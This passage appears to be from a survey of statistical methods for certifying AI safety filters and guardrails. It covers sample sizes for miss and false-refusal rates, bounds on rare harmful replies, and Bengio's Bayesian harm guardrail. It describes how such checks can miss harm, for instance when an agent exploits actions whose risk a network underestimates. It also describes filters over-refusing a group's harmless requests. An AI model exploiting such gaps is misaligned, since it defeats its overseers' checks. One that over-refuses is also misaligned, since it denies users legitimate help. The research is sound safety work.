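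Conformal risk control can limit average severity if the loss for each miss is its severity. The sample size then depends on the largest possible loss, B. To keep the average below a limit of α, the average guarantee needs at least B/α − 1 harmful requests. A high-confidence guarantee needs about 3B/α, with no misses among them. If the average loss were above α, more than a share α/B of harmful requests would have to cause some loss, and a sample that large would probably include one of them. With B = 10,000 and α = 1, the two guarantees need 9,999 and 29,956 harmful requests.

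Sampling each severity level separately is much cheaper. With 408 requests at each level and no misses, the operator can certify a 1% miss rate at all three levels with joint confidence of 95%. The average severity is then at most

(90% × 1% × 1) + (9.9% × 1% × 100) + (0.1% × 1% × 10,000) = 0.208

Sampling each level separately takes 1,224 requests, while a single mixed sample would need about 144,000 for the same limit. But to sample separately, the operator must know how common each level is and find 408 independent examples of catastrophic requests.

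If severity has no maximum, no sample can establish an upper limit on its average. An event with a probability of one in a million and a severity of one billion adds 1,000 to the average, but a sample of 30,000 requests has about a 3% chance of including it.

An evaluator can estimate the probability of exceeding each level of severity instead of averaging severity. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does this for replies that are too long or repetitive. Its method keeps the prompts with the worst replies, searches near them for prompts whose replies are at least as bad, and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach events with a probability of about one in a thousand. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations. But it generates its prompts from random numbers, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the probabilities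 are not estimates for real use.

### Reaching rarer events

The most direct way to estimate how often a new model will misbehave is to run it on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) generates new replies to old conversations, so that the developer can publish a forecast and check it after release. Eshra and colleagues point out that such estimates become imprecise when the behavior is rare enough. Three other methods are designed to get more information from each prompt. They analyze a language model's replies, so none of them directly sets a filter's threshold.

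#### How long until an unsafe reply

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, study how many replies a model must generate for a prompt to get an unsafe one. If each reply is independently unsafe with probability p, the average is 1/p. They aim to give each prompt a lower bound on the number of replies needed, with the bounds correct for 90% of prompts.

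Many prompts won't produce an unsafe reply within any affordable number of tries. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends and most of the patients are still alive, and Davidov and colleagues adapt their methods:

1. Train a model to predict from a prompt how many replies it will take, at various levels of caution.
2. For each calibration prompt, work out how many replies it would take to test the prediction. Then decide at random whether to run that test, with a probability π that is usually lower for longer tests.
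3. Count each tested prompt 1/π times, to make up for similar prompts that went untested.
4. Choose the least cautious level at which an unsafe reply comes too early for at most 10% of prompts, by this weighted count.

In the main experiment, Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, wrote about 30 million completions for 99,442 half-sentence prompts, and an automatic classifier labelled each completion as toxic or not. Over five runs, the bounds were correct for close to 90% of prompts at every budget tested. A simpler way of dividing the budget gave invalid bounds when the budget was small.

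The guarantee holds for any language model and any distribution of prompts, even if the replies to a prompt influence one another. But the prompts must be i.i.d., and the theorem guarantees less than 90%. With about 19,900 calibration prompts and 95% confidence, the guarantee is 3.2 percentage points short of 90% if every prompt is tested, and 17.6 points short if some prompts count ten times.

The bound may also fail for 10% of prompts, which is a large share. A prompt with a bound of 1,000 replies may be one of them, and could produce an unsafe reply on the first try. Davidov and colleagues also warn against picking out the prompts with the highest bounds and expecting 90% of those bounds to be correct.

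#### A proven minimum for one prompt

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to a single prompt. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so its possible replies form a tree, and the probability of a path is the product of the token probabilities along it. The method searches this tree for beginnings that are already harmful and adds up their probabilities. The true probability can't be lower than this sum, because the rest of the tree can only add to it.

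The search chooses which branches to explore by checking for internal activity typical of harmful replies. If this signal is unreliable, the search is less productive, but the bound is still valid. The bound doesn't require a distribution of prompts or a confidence level, but it does require access to the model's probabilities and a reliable test of harm.

In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and each method was limited to 1,000 tokens of computing. Ordinary sampling found no harmful reply, which showed only that the probability of one was between 0 and about 5%. The tree search proved that it was at least 4 in 10 million, so the probability could still be anywhere from there to about 5%. A reply counted as harmful if it contained a word from a short list, so some of these replies may have been of little use to an attacker.

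A lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply can show that a model fails a safety requirement, but not that it meets one. In principle, the same tree gives an upper bound, which is 1 minus the total probability of all complete replies found to be harmless. This bound would stay close to 100%, because most long replies are each very improbable.

#### Extrapolating from the worst queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) test a model on 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst of many thousands will be. They measure each test query's probability of producing the unwanted behavior, even when that probability is tiny. Then they fit a line to the ten highest values on a suitable scale and extend it to the larger number of queries.

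For example, suppose the top 1% of queries have a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from −6 to −4, a factor of 1.5. If it keeps shrinking by that factor with each step, the top 0.01% will have a probability of at least 0.2%, and the top 0.001% at least 1.7%. With 100,000 queries, a developer can expect about one in that last group.

A test of this forecasting method used queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and versions of Claude from 2024. Forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 queries were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumes a bell-shaped distribution of scores.

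This method assumes that the straight line continues beyond the data, so it is not distribution-free. A sample of 1,000 queries can't rule out a one-in-a-million query that always works. The method also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. A valid 95% upper limit would be too low at most 5% of the time. These forecasts don't guarantee that, so they are better suited to deciding what to investigate than to certifying a limit.

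Measuring the small probability of a harmful reply to a single query takes many samples. To reduce the number, Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each reply by its probability under the original model relative to the altered one. Their results matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

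### What an overall rate can hide

The certified rate is an average over requests, and some users may do much worse than average. Suppose nurses send 10% of a service's harmless requests. The filter refuses 10% of theirs, because many are about drug doses, and none of anyone else's:

| | Share of harmless requests | False-refusal rate | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 10% | 10% | 1% |
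| Everyone else | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 1% |

If the overall error rate is ε, a group that sends a share δ of the requests can have an error rate as high as ε/δ. For example, a group that sends 1% of harmless requests could have all of them refused without the overall rate going above 1%.

Smaller differences between groups are common. When Vovk calibrated the spam classifier for a 5% error rate on all messages together, the average error rate was 6.7% for messages with few dollar signs and 2.9% for messages with many. The operator can calibrate separately for any groups, as with spam and legitimate email, as long as it defines them before looking at the calibration data and the filter can tell which group a new request belongs to.

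Each group needs its own sample. To certify a 1% false-refusal rate in each of 20 groups, with joint confidence of 95%, the operator needs 597 harmless requests per group, or 11,940 in total. Certifying only the overall rate takes 299. Vovk suggests avoiding categories with fewer than about 100 cases.

Groups can overlap, since a nurse may also speak Portuguese. An operator who wants to limit false refusals in both groups can calibrate a threshold for each and use the higher one for Portuguese-speaking nurses. Both limits still hold, but more harmful requests may get through. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) avoids some of this excess caution about false refusals with a randomized method that gives exactly the intended average coverage in every group on a finite list, however much the groups overlap. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) also allows groups that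 depend on the label, such as harmful requests in Portuguese. In its high-confidence guarantee, the error within groups shrinks with the square root of the average number of samples per group, so halving the error takes four times as much data.

### Why no method can guarantee every request

The smallest possible group is a single request. A user might want a refusal filter calibrated on 1,000 labelled requests to handle one particular request correctly with 99% probability, whatever the rate for other requests. Building on a proof by Lei and Wasserman, Vovk proved that no useful method can guarantee this for every request under every distribution.

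1. Pick a request x that makes up one in a billion requests. The chance that it appears in the sample is at most one in a million.
2. Imagine two worlds that are identical except that x is harmless in world A and harmful in world B.
3. Unless x appears in the sample, the operator sees the same data in both worlds. The probability that the filter refuses x can therefore differ between them by at most one in a million.
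4. In world B, the guarantee requires the filter to refuse x at least 99% of the time. It must therefore refuse x at least 98.9999% of the time in world A, where x is harmless.

The same argument applies to every rare request, so a filter with this guarantee would have to refuse almost everything new. Vovk's theorem covers inputs that never repeat exactly, and its proof changes the labels in a tiny region around x instead of at x alone. The argument does not rule out the overall guarantees, because a mistake on x adds at most one in a billion to the overall error rate.

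Additional assumptions can help. For example, if similar requests carry similar risks, the sample provides some information about x even when x isn't in it. *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024) notes that very strong guarantees for individual inputs are possible as the sample grows without limit. For text, however, similar requests can carry different risks, because changing one word can turn a harmless request into a harmful one.

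In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) asked whether a weaker guarantee is possible, one that limits the error rate to α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of cases. Limiting the overall error rate to αδ is an easy way to achieve this. With this method, a 1% limit on the miss rate in every group that makes up at least 10% of harmful requests requires an overall limit of 0.1%, which takes a sample of 2,995 harmful requests instead of 299. For groups as small as 0.1% of harmful requests, it takes about 300,000.

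They proved, for predictions of a numerical outcome, that no distribution-free method can do essentially better than this. The reason is easy to see for a filter with a fixed threshold. Suppose it misses 0.5% of harmful requests. Put all of those into one group and add enough of the requests it catches to bring the group up to 10% of harmful requests. The miss rate in that group is 5%. (The real proof is harder, because the group has to be fixed before anyone draws the sample.)

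The result depends on allowing every conceivable group, including ones nobody would care about. Barber and colleagues show that useful guarantees are possible when the collection of groups is simple enough. Suppose an operator wants to protect every cluster of similar requests, where a cluster is everything within some distance of a point in embedding space. If each embedding has 4,096 numbers and the sample has 1,000 cases, this collection is too complex, and a method that assumes only exchangeability can again do essentially no better than tightening the overall limit.

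### A Bayesian bound for the case at hand

Bounding the risk of each action separately requires some assumption about how the world works. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that makes such an assumption. Each time the AI proposes an action, the guardrail would estimate an upper limit on the probability of harm and block the action if the limit is too high. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes current safety tests, by contrast, as spot checks, which may miss whatever the testers didn't think of.

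It starts with a list of theories about the world, each of which predicts the observations and the probability that an action will cause harm. Every theory has a prior weight, which is its plausibility before any data. Bayes' rule updates these weights as observations arrive. The guardrail then ranks the theories by their current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a share a of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. The bound is

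P(harm from this action, under the true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm from this action) under any theory kept

If a is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, this holds with probability at least 1−δ, for all actions and at all times.

The proof uses the fact that one divided by the true theory's weight never rises on average as data arrive. By a standard inequality, the chance that this quantity ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. So with probability at least 1−δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. This bound is greater than a, so the true theory stays on the list, and the highest prediction on the list is at least as high as the true theory's.

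For example, suppose three theories started with equal weight and now stand as follows:

| Theory | Current weight | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 8% | 2% |
| 3 | 2% | 40% |

The weighted average of the predictions is about 1%. With a = 0.05, the guardrail drops theory 3 and gives a limit of 2%. But for 95% confidence, a has to be below 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.017. The guardrail then keeps all three theories and gives a limit of 40%, so it would block the action if it were set to block anything above 5%.

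For this bound, Bengio and colleagues assume that the true theory is on the list with a prior weight above zero, rather than assuming exchangeability. The observations can depend on one another and the environment can change, even in response to the guardrail, provided the true theory describes how. To choose a, the operator must also know a minimum for that weight. With a million equally weighted theories and 95% confidence, a must be below 5 in 100 million, so very implausible theories could still block an action.

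(If the data are i.i.d. and the theories all differ, a simpler rule eventually works. It uses the prediction of the single theory with the highest product of weight and predicted harm. The theorem doesn't say how many observations this takes, so an operator couldn't tell when to start relying on it.)

Worlds A and B from the impossibility proof can both be theories on this list. If x has never appeared, both predict all the data equally well, so the ratio of their weights never changes. The prior alone then determines whether the guardrail blocks x. If the prior gives significant weight to harmful outcomes for every unfamiliar request, the guardrail blocks nearly all of them.

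Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simulated game in which an agent chooses among ten actions up to 25 times. The agent collects rewards, but the game ends in an explosion if a reward is too large. There were 1,024 equally weighted theories, so 95% confidence requires the parameter *a* to be below about 0.00005. With very small values of *a*, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With values close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. With intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the weighted average of the predictions.

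Small risks added up here too. A comparison guardrail that was given the true theory still failed to prevent many explosions when it allowed any action with up to a 10% chance of one. Twenty-five actions at that limit would cause at least one explosion 93% of the time.

Real systems would have far too many theories to list, so Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate the weights and to search for cautious theories. The theorem doesn't cover errors in those estimates. An agent that looks for high-reward actions might also find ones whose risk the network underestimates. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for this.
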